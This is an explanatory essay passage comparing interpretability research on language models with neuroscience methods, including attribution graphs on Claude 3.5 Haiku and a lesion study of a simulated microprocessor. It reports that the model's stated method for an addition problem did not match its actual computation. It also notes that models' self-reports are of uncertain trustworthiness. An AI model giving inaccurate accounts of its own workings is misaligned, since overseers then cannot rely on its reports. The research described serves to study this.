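Removing a unit can show that it matters, but explaining what the network does also requires identifying the steps that connect the unit to the input and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models.

The researchers used a kind of transcoder with about 30 million features to build a simplified copy of the model. In the copy, features replace the original units, and a correction makes up for the transcoder's errors. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features. A feature with an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 2 to a later feature contributes 6 to it. They removed the small contributions, grouped similar features, and drew the rest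 as a graph from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.

In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from those to features that promote the answer "Austin". It also had a weaker direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was combining two facts and partly using a shortcut.

The graph describes the simplified copy, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than finding a feature that responds to the word "Texas", because a specific change in the middle of the computation had the effect they would expect if the model worked through the proposed steps.

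In another example, the model had to write a line of verse that rhymed with "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". It had therefore chosen a possible last word in advance and written towards it, which an observer could not have known from the finished poem.

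The model's own explanation can't replace this work. When the model added 36 and 59, the researchers found that one path estimated the answer and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

Lindsey and his co-authors write that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only part of what happens in the model. The method does not explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on at each step, and some of the computation is left in the correction, which has no interpretation. Like electrical stimulation, the interventions can also put the network in a state that would not occur normally, because the researchers often suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original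 activity.

Later work shows that researchers can name features correctly and still miss the simplest explanation. In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the same model knows when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. They found features that each responded to a different range of character counts in the current line, such as around 20 or around 40. But the activity behind these features lay along a single smooth curve. The model compared its place on this curve with the line width by rotating one curve relative to another, and interventions supported this account. Each feature had a reasonable name, but a list of them would have made one continuous measurement look like many separate detectors.

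Blocking the J-space impaired some of Claude's abilities but not its fluency. This experiment follows the same logic as silencing a face patch and testing recognition of both faces and objects. Both show only that a part is necessary for certain abilities, not how it works.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Nobody can check an explanation of a face patch against the correct answer. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor at every moment, far more data than anyone has from a brain.

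"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes a lesion experiment on a simulated chip that ran three video games, in which transistors were removed one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games would start, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when removed. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong presumably belongs to a general operation, such as a step in addition, that only that game needed during the test, so it would be misleading for a neuroscientist to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

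They also looked for tuning and found that some transistors had a strong relationship with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the chip does not represent brightness this way. Other methods worked better and picked up signals such as those that coordinate the chip's timing. None led to the description an engineer would give, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, moves numbers between registers and does arithmetic.

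The same mistake is possible with face cells. Silencing ML impairs the detection of faces but not of bodies or objects, yet ML could perform a more general operation that only the faces in the experiment required. The patient's illusory faces make this less likely for the human face area, because it is hard to see why stimulating a general-purpose circuit would make someone see two eyes and a mouth.

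A brain is also different from a chip. A chip uses the same adder for every program, while large parts of the cortex specialise. Losing one transistor can stop a chip, but the brain loses neurons all the time without obvious effects. Three games are also a very narrow set of behaviours, and a real neuroscientist would design new tests after the first surprising result. These points make it unfair to conclude that neuroscience can't work, but they don't weaken the more modest conclusion that tuning and lesions can both give clear results that suggest the wrong explanation.

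An explanation should therefore do more than fit the recordings. It should predict what the chip does when running a new program. For a network, a strong test is to build a part from the description and see whether it works as a replacement. Olah and colleagues did this by setting the weights of curve detectors by hand, but nobody has done anything comparable for a face patch.

### Where does the explanation lie?

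Part of the disagreement is about what kind of explanation to look for. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed. Their example is a cash register:

| Level | What it describes | Cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system does, and why | It adds prices |
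| Algorithmic | The steps and the form of the information | It adds decimal digits from right to left and carries |
| Implementation | The physical parts | Its wheels or electronic circuits |

An explanation at one level doesn't replace explanations at the others. Two cash registers can follow the same steps with different parts, or reach the same total by different steps. He et al. argue that research on artificial networks has concentrated on implementation, with some work on algorithms, and has paid too little attention to what the whole system computes.

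The name "face cell" doesn't fit neatly at any level of explanation. From it we learn something about a physical part and the information it carries, but not which steps produce that information or how the animal uses it. The same is true of the name "Texas feature" until somebody traces the path from that feature to the output "Austin".

Olah and colleagues expect to find the explanation in the trained network's features and the circuits that connect them. Their curve detectors are the best argument for this view. Their description of these units is short, predicts how the units respond to new curves, and identifies the weights that produce the response.

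Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019) that a description of what a whole network does may never be short. A programmer can write the code to train an object recogniser in fewer than 100 lines, but the trained network has millions of weights that contain knowledge about many kinds of object. The architecture, objective and learning rule are therefore far easier to understand than the tuning and connections they produce. Lillicrap and Kording suspect the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists would do better to study the rules of learning and development.

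Experiments on how face units develop give this view some support. Someone who knows the objective and the photographs used in contrastive training can understand why face-selective units are useful without tracing any weights. Raising monkeys without letting them see faces is the same kind of experiment, because it changes what the monkeys learn from rather than altering the adult brain directly.

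But 100 lines of code are a short explanation only if we leave out the data. The standard version of AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs, and much of the information in its weights comes from them. We also can't tell from the code whether the trained network will mistake a particular wall socket for a face. We would have to train the network and test it, which would give us a prediction of sorts but hardly an explanation. Two networks with the same code and data can also make different mistakes if they start with different random weights. The code and data explain what the networks have in common but not these differences, which are in their weights.

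A thought experiment from AI safety forums helps compare the two approaches. Aliens send us a trained image classifier before anyone has invented machine learning. Most scientists start cataloguing its parts, such as detectors for corners and red circles, and may never finish. A few work out that somebody produced it by adjusting weights to reduce errors on labelled pictures, so they can explain in a page where all the parts came from. Both groups are right, but only the scientists cataloguing parts can say which one to change if the classifier confuses beds with benches.

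Which explanation is better therefore depends on how it will be used. The recipe is more useful for building another network that recognises faces, or for predicting whether one will develop face units. Finding out why a particular network gave a particular answer requires knowing its features and circuits. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest against the hope that a person could understand a complete list of features. A list of 30 million features that explains a quarter of the prompts is some evidence for their view.

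### Clues and full understanding

People on the same forums distinguish "ersatz" interpretability from the "real" kind. Ersatz interpretability gives clues, such as that the network is probably detecting a curve in the picture. Real interpretability would mean fully understanding what the network does, how and why. Most of what we know about face cells is of the ersatz kind. Scientists can tell from the cells' firing that a face is probably present, and can even reconstruct the face, without knowing how the brain computed the response.

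Clues can be very useful without explaining the network. For example, a classifier can detect harmful intent from a language model's activity without explaining how the model works. One could argue that clues and explanations are ends of a spectrum, since every explanation leaves something out and better ones leave out less. But clues may be reliable in typical cases and fail in unusual ones, which is a problem for anyone who needs to know how a system behaves at its worst. A more complete explanation has a better chance of covering those cases, but only if a person can follow it. A physicist, for example, may have concepts that most people would not understand even if somebody pointed to the neurons involved.

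A more optimistic argument, from around 2021, begins with how much neuroscientists have learned with crude tools. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that a current in certain parts of a rat's brain was rewarding, and in 1963 Robert Heath reported similar effects in people. These researchers had only a few electrodes, each far larger than a neuron, and no theory of how the brain learns. Researchers with access to every weight of an artificial network seemed to have achieved less. On this view, brains did not evolve to be easy to read, so it should be possible to build capable networks that are much easier to read than today's.

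The patient who saw faces on a ball could be another example, but his case also shows what is wrong with the argument, because researchers can find a place where a current has a striking effect without understanding the circuit. Olds and Milner, for instance, did not learn how the rat's brain calculates reward. The public is also more likely to hear about neuroscience's successes than its failures. And people can help the experimenter by lying or telling the truth on request, or by describing what they see, while it is less clear how far one can trust a language model's account of itself.

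Brains no longer seem easier to influence predictably than artificial neural networks, if they ever were. Since 2021, researchers have been able to replace a language model's representation of Texas with one of California and follow the effects step by step. That intervention is more precise than any stimulation of a face patch.

One part of the argument that is easier to test is the suggestion that brains are readable partly because each neuron connects to only a small share of the others, so a later neuron can't easily piece together a concept from thousands of neurons. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, they isolated small circuits in which many of the units and connections had a clear meaning. Models with fewer connections were easier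 to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not yet keep the circuits interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights.
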